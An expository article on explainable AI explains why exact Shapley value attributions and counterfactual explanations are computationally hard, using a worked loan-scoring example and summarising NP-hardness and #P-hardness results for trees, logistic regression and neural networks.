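# Why exact Shapley and counterfactual feature explanations are intractable, and how they are approximated

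## What Shapley attributions and counterfactual explanations compute

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show why a model produced its output. A model is a function that takes a list of input features, such as an applicant's income, debts and credit history, and returns a number or a category. Training fits that function to past examples. The result is often an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees or a neural network with millions of parameters, which nobody can understand by reading it. Two common kinds of explanation don't require reading the model. A *feature attribution* assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. A *counterfactual explanation* is an altered version of the input, as close as possible to the original, that receives the outcome the person wanted. Both are easy to define, but for most useful models, computing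 either one exactly can take time that grows exponentially with the number of features.

The usual example is a loan decision, in which a bank's model scores each application and the bank lends if the score reaches a threshold. The application whose score needs explaining is the *instance*, and an explanation of that one score is *local*. A rejected applicant wants a local explanation. Schleich and Zhang (2021), in *GeCo*, contrast this with a global explanation, which covers the entire model and is mostly useful to people debugging it.

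### Sharing out a score

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to split a group's earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's marginal contribution is the profit with that employee minus the profit without. This difference depends on who else is there. For example, a second cashier adds little on a quiet day but a lot when the first one can't keep up. The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging what an employee adds on arrival over every possible order in which the employees could arrive one at a time.

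For a model, the features are the employees. A *coalition* S is a subset of the n features that count as present, with the rest absent, and the *value function* v(S) gives the model's output for that coalition. The Shapley value of feature i is then

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(\pi^{<i}\cup\{i\})-v(\pi^{<i})\right]$$

where π runs over all n! orders and π^{<i} is the set of features that come before i. Many orders repeat the same comparison. If S is the set that comes before i, its members can stand in |S|! different orders and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and the marginal contribution of i is the same in all of them. Collecting these repeats gives the subset form, which is the one most papers print:

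$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

Here N is the set of all features. The two forms always give the same number.

Suppose the bank's model has three yes-or-no features: high income (I), low debt (D) and long credit history (H). An absent feature takes the value "no". The applicant has all three, and the model's scores are these:

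| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| I | 30 |
| D | 20 |
| H | 10 |
| I, D | 60 |
| I, H | 30 |
| D, H | 40 |
| I, D, H | 80 |

Three features can be added in six orders. In each row below, the score starts at 10 and ends at 80, and each cell shows how much the score rises when that feature is added.

| Order | I adds | D adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, H | 20 | 30 | 20 |
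| I, H, D | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| D, I, H | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| D, H, I | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| H, I, D | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| H, D, I | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| **Average** | **30** | **30** | **10** |

So income receives 30, debt 30 and history 10. These add up to 70, the difference between the applicant's score of 80 and the starting score of 10. The subset form gives the same answer for income. It weights the coalitions "none" and "D, H" by 1/3 each and "D" and "H" by 1/6 each, so the sum is 20/3 + 40/3 + 40/6 + 20/6 = 30.

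Why average over orders, and not, say, switch off one feature at a time and record the drop? In this table, removing income from the full application costs 40 points, removing debt costs 50 and removing history costs 20. Those drops add up to 110, although there are only 70 points to explain, because income and debt are worth more together than apart and each drop counts the joint bonus again. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions at once, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list under the names efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. For a value function v they amount to the following:

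- **Efficiency.** The attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), the score with everything present minus the score with nothing present.
- **Symmetry.** If two features add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither, they receive equal attributions.
- **Dummy.** A feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- **Linearity.** If one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

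A reader who sees only the Shapley values 30, 30 and 10 cannot tell how the features in the loan table combine to produce the score. Income and debt both get 30, but they are not symmetric, because income alone brings the score to 30 and debt alone brings it only to 20. History adds nothing by itself or when added to income, but it is not a dummy, because it adds 20 points whenever low debt is already present.

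Sources list the axioms differently. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's own three axioms, in which the dummy condition is part of efficiency. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the application of Shapley values to model predictions and also the name of a software library. The paper derives the same formula from a different set of conditions. The main one is consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition. The others are a requirement that the attributions sum to the prediction and a technical condition on missing inputs.

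### Three meanings of an absent feature

The uniqueness result takes the value function as given, but a model does not determine one by itself. Most models need a number for every feature, so the value function has to specify what replaces the absent ones. The loan table treated "absent" as "no", which was one choice. Three choices dominate the literature. In the definitions below, f is the model, x is the instance, and f(x_S; z) is the model's output when the features in S keep their values from x and all the others take their values from z.

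| Version | Value function | I | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline SHAP | $v(S)=f(x_S;b)$, with b a fixed reference input | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Interventional SHAP | $v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z}[f(x_S;z)]$, with z drawn without regard to $x_S$ | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Conditional SHAP | $v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z}[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S]$ | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 |

The three right-hand columns apply each definition to the same applicant and the same model. The last two rows also need *background data*, the sample of rows that supplies values for absent features. Here it consists of two past applicants, one with none of the three features (score 10) and one with all of them (score 80). Take the coalition in which only income is present. Interventional SHAP fills in debt and history from each past applicant in turn, giving scores of 30 and 80 and an average of 55. Conditional SHAP keeps only past applicants who match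 on income, which leaves the one with all three features and gives a value of 80. Every other non-empty coalition also has a conditional value of 80, so the first feature added gets all 35 points between the average score of 45 and the applicant's 80. Averaging over all orders gives each feature a third of 35.

The example is extreme because it has only two rows of background data, but the difference between the versions is real. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the interventional and conditional value functions agree only when the features are independent, and incomes and debts seldom are. Confusingly, Chen and colleagues call the interventional version "marginal", and Sundararajan and Najmi call it "random baseline". Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional formula and then, to make it computable, suggested assuming that the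 features are independent, which turns it into the interventional one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard, while Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, point out that two of the most popular algorithms, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, typically compute the interventional one. A published "SHAP value" may therefore be either, and researchers still disagree about which way of filling in absent features is right.

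### The nearest application that succeeds

A counterfactual explanation names some variables, their actual values, and other values that would have produced a different decision with everything else unchanged. Unlike a Shapley attribution, it does not divide up a score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations as something a bank could give an applicant without revealing how its model works. In their example, the bank turned down an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. Many counterfactuals can explain the same decision, and Wachter and colleagues take as ideal the one that changes the values as little as possible. They call it the "closest possible world", a notion from the philosophy of counterfactuals.

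Schleich and Zhang write this as a constrained minimization. In slightly adapted notation:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge t,\quad x'\in P,\quad x'\in F(x)$$

Here x is the instance, x′ the altered version, d a measure of distance and t the approval threshold. P is the set of *plausible* inputs, meaning those that could exist in the real world. It excludes, for example, an application with a postcode from one city and an address in another. F(x) is the set of inputs that are *feasible* from x, meaning those this particular applicant could reach. Since people can't get younger, a counterfactual in which the applicant is five years younger may be plausible, but it isn't feasible and the applicant can't act on it.

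Counterfactual explanations also require a choice of distance. The simplest distance is the number of features that change. For numerical features, Schleich and Zhang divide each change by the feature's range, so if incomes in the data span £150,000, a rise of £15,000 counts as 0.1. They then combine the number of changes, the average change and the largest change, using weights set by the user. Different weights can make different applications the closest, just as different value functions give different Shapley values.

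The loan table is enough to find a counterfactual. Suppose the bank approves scores of at least 50, and an applicant with a long credit history, low income and high debt scores 10. Raising income alone would bring the score to 30, lowering debt alone would bring it to 40, and doing both would bring it to 80. Without the credit history, the score could reach at most 60, and only with both of the other changes. The closest counterfactual therefore changes income and debt. If the applicant cannot raise their income, a feasibility rule that holds income fixed leaves no solution, because the highest remaining score is 40.

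The Shapley attributions for this same applicant are all zero, so they don't help the applicant. Low income and high debt are already the values in the all-"no" baseline, so switching them on or off changes nothing, and a long history alone adds nothing either. The zeros are correct because the applicant's score equals the baseline score, which leaves no difference to divide among the features. A Shapley attribution divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score, while a counterfactual concerns the distance between the application and an approval, which is what the applicant cares about.

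A counterfactual is not always unique. To show how close the decision was for the applicant who scored 80, a bank could report either of two single changes that would lead to rejection: losing the high income (a score of 40) or losing the low debt (a score of 30). Wachter and colleagues suggest that several diverse counterfactuals will often be more useful than a single nearest one.

### Counting the work

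The subset formula needs v(S) for every coalition. Each feature is either in or out, so there are 2^n coalitions, which is 8 for the loan table and about a million for 20 features. All n Shapley values use the same coalition values, so computing all of them takes no more model evaluations than computing one. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that an interventional Shapley value is the average of the baseline Shapley values computed against each background row separately, so with m rows the formula takes m × 2^n model evaluations. The conditional version needs a separate conditional distribution for every coalition, and in practice these distributions must be estimated from data.

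At a million coalitions a second, and with a single background row, the times are as follows:

| Features | Coalitions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 36 years |
| 60 | about 1.2 quintillion | 36,500 years |

With a hundred background rows and the model still running a million times a second, the time in the last entry would rise to 3.65 million years. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more features in the same time. Working through the orders one by one would take far longer, since 60 features can be ordered in about 8 × 10^81 ways.

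This shows that adding up the formula's terms one by one is slow, but not that Shapley values are hard to compute, because long sums sometimes have shortcuts. One example is the sum of the products of all 2^n subsets of n numbers, where the empty subset counts as 1. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 24, which also equals (1 + 1)(1 + 2)(1 + 3). In general, the sum equals the product of all the terms "one plus the number", so for 60 numbers, 59 multiplications replace about a quintillion additions. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) uses this identity to speed up a sum over coalitions.

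A less obvious case is counting a network's spanning trees, which are sets of links that connect every point without forming a loop. A network of 20 points with a link between every pair has about 2.6 × 10^23 spanning trees, but a computer can count them exactly and quickly by calculating a single determinant. Whether the Shapley sum is intractable for a given kind of model therefore depends on whether it has a similar shortcut, and showing that it has none requires a proof about every possible algorithm.

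### What "hard" means

Such proofs use the terms of complexity theory, which measures an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input. A problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. With 60 features, an algorithm that takes n^3 steps for n features needs 216,000 steps, while one that takes 2^n needs over a quintillion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes polynomial growth as the touchstone of feasibility and exponential growth as the traditional mark of infeasibility.

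The class NP contains yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if it can't quickly find one. An example is "Is there an application within five changes of this one that the bank would approve?" To check a proposed application, the computer counts the changes and runs the model once. NP includes every problem in P. Most researchers believe it also contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved this.

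A *reduction* makes it possible to prove a statement about all algorithms without examining each one. Van den Broeck and colleagues use the standard definition, in which problem A reduces to problem B if a polynomial-time algorithm could solve A given a helper that answers questions of type B instantly. A fast method for B would then give a fast method for A, so if A is known to be hard, B must be hard too. To show that Shapley values are hard to compute, one therefore has to show that a helper that computes them could be used to solve a problem already known to be hard. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and such a problem has no fast general algorithm unless P = NP.

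Counting solutions can be harder than finding one. In the loan table, "does any combination of features reach 50?" is an NP question, and "how many do?" is the matching counting question (the answer is two). The class #P, pronounced "sharp P", consists of counting questions of this sort, and a problem is *#P-hard* if all of them reduce to it. Knowing the count settles the yes-or-no question, but counting can be hard even when the yes-or-no question is easy. Suppose an approval policy is a list of a hundred alternatives, such as "income is high and debt is low" or "history is long and there is a guarantor". Finding an applicant who qualifies is easy, because satisfying any one line is enough. Counting all who qualify is harder, because some applicants satisfy several lines and must be counted only once. *Lecture 11* (Rubinfeld and Dour, 2026), notes from an MIT course on randomness and computation,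 lists this problem as #P-complete, meaning that it is #P-hard and itself belongs to #P. #P-hard is a stronger label than NP-hard. Lecture slides by Ngo explain that a polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-complete problem would imply P = NP, whereas nobody knows whether P = NP would make counting easy.

Some #P-hard problems still allow good approximations. A *fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme*, or FPRAS, takes an error tolerance ε and returns an answer within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, with probability at least 3/4, in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε. With ε = 0.1 and a true count of 1,000, the answer must be between 909 and 1,100. Repeating the run and taking the median makes the probability of failure as small as desired. The approval policy above has an FPRAS. But if the policy is instead a list of conditions that must all hold, each of which can be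 satisfied in a few ways, Rubinfeld and Dour show that an FPRAS would give a fast randomized algorithm for an NP-complete problem. Because the error is relative, an FPRAS must return zero when the true count is zero, so it has to distinguish a count of zero from a count of one. Likewise, for a feature whose Shapley value is zero, an FPRAS would have to return exactly zero, which is a much stricter requirement than being within two points.

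All of these labels describe the worst case. By convention, an algorithm's running time for a given input size is its time on the slowest input of that size. If computing Shapley values is #P-hard for neural networks, then under the usual assumptions no fast method works for every network, though many particular networks may be easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* defend the convention on the ground that worst-case complexity often turns out to be the more reliable guide to difficulty. An average over inputs depends on which inputs are typical, and nobody has a good account of that for trained models. The labels also describe how running time grows with input size, so they have little bearing on small problems. A bank whose model uses 15 features has 32,768 coalitions to evaluate, which at a million per second takes about a thirtieth of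 a second per background row.

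## Why exact Shapley values are hard to compute

Some long sums can be computed quickly, so the number of coalitions alone does not make Shapley values hard to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues study the simplest setting, where the features are independent. They prove that for any model, computing the SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for either one gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the other. The theorem covers both interventional and conditional SHAP, which coincide when features are independent. It assumes that each feature takes finitely many values and that one run of the model takes polynomial time.

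### Averages from attributions, and attributions from averages

Getting the average from the attributions takes one line. By efficiency, the attributions sum to the instance's score minus the average score, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f]=f(x)-\sum_i\phi_i$$

If we have the attributions for an input, we can find the model's average output by running the model once on that input and subtracting the sum of the attributions from the result. In the loan table, if each of the three features is "yes" with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the average of the eight scores is 35. The attributions for the applicant who scored 80 therefore sum to 45, and subtracting 45 from 80 gives the average.

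The other direction starts from a helper that returns the model's average output for any choice of feature probabilities. Suppose the model has n + 1 yes-or-no features and we want the attribution of one of them, say income. Let f₁ be the model with income fixed at the instance's value and f₀ the model with income fixed at the other value, so both are functions of the remaining n features. Write E[g | S] for the average of a function g when the features in S keep the instance's values. If a random applicant's income matches the instance's with probability p, then adding income to a coalition S raises its value by (1 − p)(E[f₁ | S] − E[f₀ | S]). The factor is 1 − p because income already matches with probability p when it is not in the coalition.

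The Shapley weight of a coalition depends only on its size, so coalitions of the same size can share one total. Let V_k(g) be the sum of E[g | S] over all coalitions of k features. Then

$$\phi=(1-p)\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}\left[V_k(f_1)-V_k(f_0)\right]$$

It remains to find the totals V_0 to V_n without listing the coalitions. Pick a positive number z, and for each of the n features flip a coin that lands heads with probability z/(1 + z). On heads the feature joins the coalition and keeps the instance's value. On tails it takes a random value as usual. A feature that used to match the instance with probability p now matches with probability

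$$p'=\frac{z}{1+z}+\frac{p}{1+z}=\frac{p+z}{1+z}$$

The features are still independent, so the helper can return the average under these shifted probabilities, E_z[g]. The same average is also a sum over coalitions, because the coins produce any particular coalition of size k with probability z^k/(1 + z)^n. Equating the two gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}z^k\,V_k(g)=(1+z)^n\,\mathbb{E}_z[g]$$

Van den Broeck and colleagues derive this identity algebraically, using the shortcut for sums of products. Each value of z gives one linear equation in the n + 1 unknown totals, so n + 1 different values give enough equations to solve for them. The coefficients are powers of z and form a Vandermonde matrix, which is invertible when the values of z are all different. The system therefore has exactly one solution, and solving it takes about n³ steps.

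For income in the loan table there are two other features, so three values of z are enough:

| z | Probability of "yes" | Average score, high income | Average score, low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 63.75 | 28.75 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 68.89 | 32.22 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 71.56 | 34.06 |

Multiplying the high-income averages by (1 + z)² gives 255, 620 and 1,145, and solving the equations gives V_0 = 50, V_1 = 125 and V_2 = 80. The low-income averages give 20, 55 and 40 in the same way. Income's attribution is therefore ½ × (30/3 + 70/6 + 40/3) = 17.5. The attributions of debt and history are 20 and 7.5, and the three add up to 45, as required.

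For features with more than two values, Van den Broeck and colleagues first reduce each feature to "matches" or "doesn't match", because an attribution depends on whether the feature matches the instance. They then apply the same argument.

When features are independent, the hard part is averaging the model's output over possible inputs, not summing over coalitions. For a model with 60 features, 120 of these averages replace more than a quintillion coalition values in computing one attribution. But 60 yes-or-no features also allow more than a quintillion different inputs, and for some models there is no quick way to average over them.

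The theorem does not apply to baseline SHAP, whose hardness must be proved separately. Baseline attributions sum to f(x) − f(b), which takes only two runs of the model to compute, so an algorithm that computes the attributions does not yield the model's average output.

### Models that are hard to average

For a model that returns 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", averaging is counting. If all 2^n combinations of features are equally likely, the average is the fraction that the model accepts. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, write the link as a formula:

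$$\#\text{accepted}=2^n\left(f(x)-\sum_i\phi_i\right)$$

With the approval threshold at 50, the bank accepts two of the eight combinations in the loan table. The attributions of an accepted applicant sum to 1 − 2/8 = 3/4, from which the formula recovers the number of accepted combinations, 8 × (1 − 3/4) = 2. Computing SHAP values is therefore #P-hard for any class of models for which counting the accepted inputs is #P-hard. One such class is approval policies that list alternatives, or formulas in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF).

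Logistic regression is also in the hard group, which is more surprising because it is among the simplest models in use. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total t into a probability using σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}). Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that averaging this probability is #P-hard even when all combinations of features are equally likely. They reduce from the problem of counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

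A model's average output can be used to count the ways to split a set of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 sum to 6, so each group must sum to 3. Suppose each number has a yes-or-no feature, and the weights make t a huge positive number when the chosen numbers sum to at least 3 and a huge negative number otherwise. The model's output is then almost exactly 1 for five of the eight subsets and almost exactly 0 for the other three, so the average is almost exactly 5/8. The complements of those three subsets are the subsets that sum to more than 3, so there are three of these as well. The remaining 5 − 3 = 2 subsets sum to exactly 3, and they are {3} and {1, 2}, the two groups in the only equal split.

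This hardness has two practical limits. First, it applies only to explanations of the probability, because the total t, known as the log-odds, is a weighted sum whose attributions are easy to compute. Second, the proof requires weights with many digits. If a logistic regression has 60 yes-or-no features and weights between −10 and 10, rounded to three decimals, t has at most about 600,000 possible values, and a computer can tabulate the probability of each by adding one feature at a time.

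Computing exact Shapley values is also #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid activations. Each neuron in these networks is a logistic regression, so a method that worked for every such network would also work for logistic regression. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that the problem is #P-hard for naive Bayes classifiers too, because their output probability has the same form as that of a logistic regression.

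### When features depend on one another

Incomes, debts and credit histories are not independent. A *naive Bayes* distribution is a mild departure from independence in which one variable influences all the others, and the others are independent of each other once its value is known. Suppose employment influences income, debt and credit history in this way, and the bank uses a trivial model that returns 1 for an employed applicant and 0 for anyone else. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that, with naive Bayes data, it is NP-hard to decide whether the conditional SHAP value of the one feature the model uses exceeds a given threshold.

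Each coalition value is easy to compute here. For a coalition without employment, it is the probability that the applicant has a job, given the features in the coalition. By Bayes' rule, each of those features contributes its own weight of evidence, and σ turns the total into a probability. But the Shapley value averages these probabilities over all coalitions. This requires averaging σ over all subsets of a list of weights, the same problem that makes logistic regression hard. The coin-flipping argument no longer helps, because fixing an applicant's income also changes the odds that the applicant has a job. The problem is hard for every model class that includes a model depending only on employment, even simple ones such as linear regression and decision trees.

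Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing conditional SHAP values is also #P-hard when a dataset replaces the probability model, again for models that return the value of a single feature. Yet averaging any model over a dataset takes only one pass, because m rows contain at most m different inputs. The equivalence between computing SHAP values and computing averages therefore depends on the features being independent.

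The difficulty is in knowing how many rows match each coalition. The proof uses a formula with one yes-or-no variable for each row and one for each feature. Wherever a row disagrees with the instance on a feature, the formula requires the row's variable or the feature's variable to be "yes". A feature set to "no" belongs to the coalition. A row that disagrees with the instance on any feature in the coalition must therefore be "yes", while a row that matches on all of them can be either, so a coalition with r matching rows contributes 2^r solutions. In the loan example, the background data were two past applicants, one with all three features and one with none. For an instance with all three features, the empty coalition matches both rows and the other seven match one each, so the formula has 4 + 7 × 2 = 18 solutions. Counting the solutions of such formulas is #P-hard, and a method that computes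 conditional SHAP values could do this counting if applied to several related datasets. The result also covers the problem for which Lundberg and colleagues first described TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for tree models.

### A map of the hard and easy cases

Marzouk and colleagues combine these results with new ones and list them separately for the three SHAP versions. Their most general kind of data comes from a *hidden Markov model*, in which features appear one after another and each feature's probabilities depend on a hidden state that changes randomly. Independent features, naive Bayes data and finite datasets are special cases. In the table, a regression tree ensemble returns the weighted sum of its trees' outputs, while a classification ensemble returns the class that wins a vote among its trees. The entries apply to explanations of a single prediction.

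| Model | Data | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, regression tree ensembles, linear regression | Independent | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| | Dataset | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| | Hidden Markov | polynomial | polynomial | #P-hard |
| Classification tree ensembles | Independent | NP-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| | Dataset | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
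| | Hidden Markov | NP-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Sigmoid neural networks | Independent | hard unless P = coNP | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| | Dataset | hard unless P = coNP | hard unless P = coNP | no entry |
| | Hidden Markov | hard unless P = coNP | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Baseline SHAP uses a single reference input and no distribution, so its entry is the same for all three kinds of data. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP and contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". P equals coNP exactly when P equals NP.

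Some of the map's labels differ from those in its sources. The map labels conditional SHAP on a dataset "NP-hard", but Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard, and the 2022 journal version of their paper keeps that label. The same mismatch occurs for sigmoid networks with independent features. The two labels are consistent, but in both cases the map's label is weaker than the proven result. The map has no entry for sigmoid networks on a dataset, but this case is also #P-hard because the theorem about datasets covers it.

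The map correctly labels conditional SHAP for decision trees with hidden Markov data "#P-hard", but the derivation seems to overstate what it proves. Marzouk and colleagues derive the label from the naive Bayes theorem, which establishes only NP-hardness. #P-hardness follows instead because a dataset is a special case of a hidden Markov model, and conditional SHAP on a dataset is #P-hard.

### Trees that add and trees that vote

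The same hundred trees can be easy or hard to explain, depending on how the ensemble combines them. If it adds their outputs, each feature's Shapley value for the ensemble is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees, because Shapley values are linear in the model. This does not hold if the trees vote, because the last step, which turns the total into a yes or a no, is not linear.

Marzouk and colleagues show how much difference that step makes with a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of yes-or-no values satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause gives three alternatives, at least one of which must hold, such as "A is yes, or B is no, or C is yes". For m clauses, they build one small tree per clause, which votes "yes" if the clause holds and an additional feature, the switch, is also "yes". They then add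 m − 1 trees that always vote "no". A majority of the 2m − 1 trees is m, so all m clause trees must vote "yes" for the ensemble to accept an input. This happens exactly when the switch is "yes" and every clause holds.

Take an instance in which every feature is "yes" and a baseline in which every feature is "no". Each coalition corresponds to one assignment of values to the formula's variables. Turning on the switch adds 1 if that assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The switch's baseline SHAP value is positive exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast way to compute it would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The construction also accounts for the #P-hard entry for independent features, because the number of inputs the ensemble accepts equals the number of solutions.

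A bank that uses a tree ensemble can often avoid the problem by explaining the summed score that it compares with the threshold, instead of the final yes-or-no decision. Converting that score into a probability with the sigmoid σ makes exact computation hard again. An ensemble of trees with one split each, followed by σ, is a logistic regression on yes-or-no features, so computing its SHAP values is #P-hard when the features are independent.

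Marzouk and colleagues show that even baseline SHAP, the version that needs no data, is hard to compute for networks of sigmoid neurons. Their proof turns a hard question about weighted voting into a SHAP computation. Suppose three shareholders have 3, 3 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 6 to pass. The third shareholder never makes a difference, because the first two have 6 votes together and neither can reach 6 with only the third. With many shareholders, deciding whether a particular one never makes a difference is coNP-complete. A network of sigmoid neurons can imitate the vote closely enough that a feature's baseline SHAP value exceeds a small threshold exactly when the corresponding shareholder can make a difference.

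They also study recurrent networks with ReLU activations. These networks read an input one symbol at a time, and the activations replace negative numbers with zero. It is NP-hard to tell whether such a network accepts at least one string of a given length. Computing the attributions for one string would be enough to determine this, because they sum to the network's output for that string minus the fraction of all strings of that length that it accepts. Interventional SHAP is therefore NP-hard for recurrent networks even when the symbols are independent.

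### Why the interventional version is easier for trees

For decision trees and linear regression, interventional SHAP is easy to compute exactly, but conditional SHAP is not. On a dataset, the interventional version averages one baseline value per background row, and each of these takes polynomial time to compute for a tree. The conditional version needs the rows that match each coalition of features, and there are exponentially many coalitions. Marzouk and colleagues prove that for hidden Markov data, the interventional version still takes polynomial time, while the conditional version cannot be computed in polynomial time unless P = NP.

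The baseline version is easier to compute for some models, but that does not settle which version gives the better explanation. Both are hard to compute for classification ensembles and neural networks. Any model with hard baseline SHAP values also has hard interventional ones over a dataset, because a baseline is a dataset with a single row.

### Narrow networks and shallow networks

In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) identify which part of a neural network's structure makes exact SHAP values hard to compute. They do this for *binarized* networks, whose weights and activations can only be −1 or +1. Each neuron in such a network counts the inputs whose signs match those of their weights, and outputs +1 if the count reaches its threshold R. The results apply to interventional SHAP where the features are independent, come from a dataset or follow certain richer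 distributions.

The problem is NP-hard even for networks with only one hidden layer, because one layer is enough to encode a list of clauses like those in 3-SAT. Each hidden neuron fires if its clause is satisfied, and the output neuron fires only if all the hidden neurons do. The hidden layer does have to grow with the number of clauses.

If a network's width, the number of neurons in a layer, stays below a fixed bound, its SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time however deep it is. This works because little information has to be stored when the features are processed one at a time. Each neuron in the first layer needs only a running count, which can stop at R, so W neurons have roughly R^W possible combinations of counts. The final counts determine everything the deeper layers do. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz convert the network into a chain of small arrays, called a *tensor train*,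 in time R^W multiplied by a polynomial in the depth and the number of features. Computing the SHAP values from the tensor train then takes polynomial time.

With width 3 and threshold 10, R^W is 1,000. With width 100 and the same threshold, it is 10^100, which is too large to be practical, and real networks often have much wider layers. R can also grow with the number of features, so for a fixed width the running time is polynomial, but the exponent depends on the width. If both R and W are small constants, the exponent no longer depends on them. The theorem therefore identifies width as the source of the difficulty, but it does not make ordinary networks easy to explain. Networks with unrestricted weights are harder still, because even a single sigmoid neuron is intractable.

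### Approximating and ranking

There is an FPRAS for counting the applicants that the approval policy of alternatives accepts. Arenas and colleagues show that there is none for computing the policy's SHAP values, assuming NP ≠ RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes" and while missing a true "yes" at most half the time.

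Take any policy and add a rule that an applicant with a guarantor qualifies automatically. Suppose the applicant being explained has a guarantor and all combinations of features are equally likely. The guarantor's SHAP value is zero if the old policy already accepted everybody, because the guarantor then never makes a difference, and positive if the old policy rejected anyone. An approximation with a relative error below 100 percent must also be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so we could use it to decide whether the old policy accepts everybody. That problem is coNP-complete for policies that may also require features to be absent. The argument therefore rules out efficient approximation within any fixed relative error below 100 percent, which is a much weaker guarantee than an FPRAS offers.

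That proof relies on the special status of zero, but Arenas and colleagues prove the same result for policies in which each alternative requires at most two features and none requires a feature to be absent. It is trivial to check whether such a policy accepts everybody. The proof uses cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Each point becomes a feature, and each pair of points without a link becomes an alternative that accepts any applicant who has both features. The policy then rejects exactly those applicants whose features form a clique, and the SHAP value of an added guarantor is a weighted count of these cliques. It is NP-hard to distinguish a network with a clique of m points from one whose cliques all have at most m/3 points. Arenas and colleagues replace each point with many linked copies, which makes the SHAP values in the two cases differ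 so much that even a crude estimate would tell them apart.

The SHAP values in this construction are very small. For a network of 10 points with 100 copies of each and m = 6, the guarantor's value is at least 2^−411 if the large clique exists and at most 2^−591 if it doesn't. These bounds differ by a factor of 2^180, but if a bank reported zero in both cases, the error would be too small for any applicant to notice. The theorem rules out guarantees of relative error but allows guarantees of absolute error, such as "within 0.01 of the true value", which is why random sampling can still work.

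Arenas and colleagues prove that even ordering features by their SHAP values can be hard. Given a policy whose alternatives each require at most three features, with none required to be absent, no fast randomized algorithm can always determine which of two features has the larger SHAP value, unless NP = RP. With such an algorithm, one could estimate an unknown SHAP value to within a fixed relative error by comparing it with values they had already calculated for a family of reference networks, and the clique argument rules this out. The comparison is hard only when the two SHAP values are nearly tied, differing by an amount as tiny as the values above.

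### What the proofs assume

All of these results depend on unproven assumptions. The results on exact computation assume P ≠ NP. Those on approximation and ranking assume NP ≠ RP, which is stronger because RP lies between P and NP. Researchers widely believe both assumptions, but P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. A proof that P = NP would also show that NP = RP, so the theorems on approximation and ranking would no longer rule out efficient algorithms.

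The proofs also assume that features have finitely many values, whereas incomes and debts vary almost continuously. Marzouk and colleagues note that the results for trees and tree ensembles are the same for continuous features, and that the hardness results for neural networks still hold.

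## Models whose Shapley values can be computed exactly

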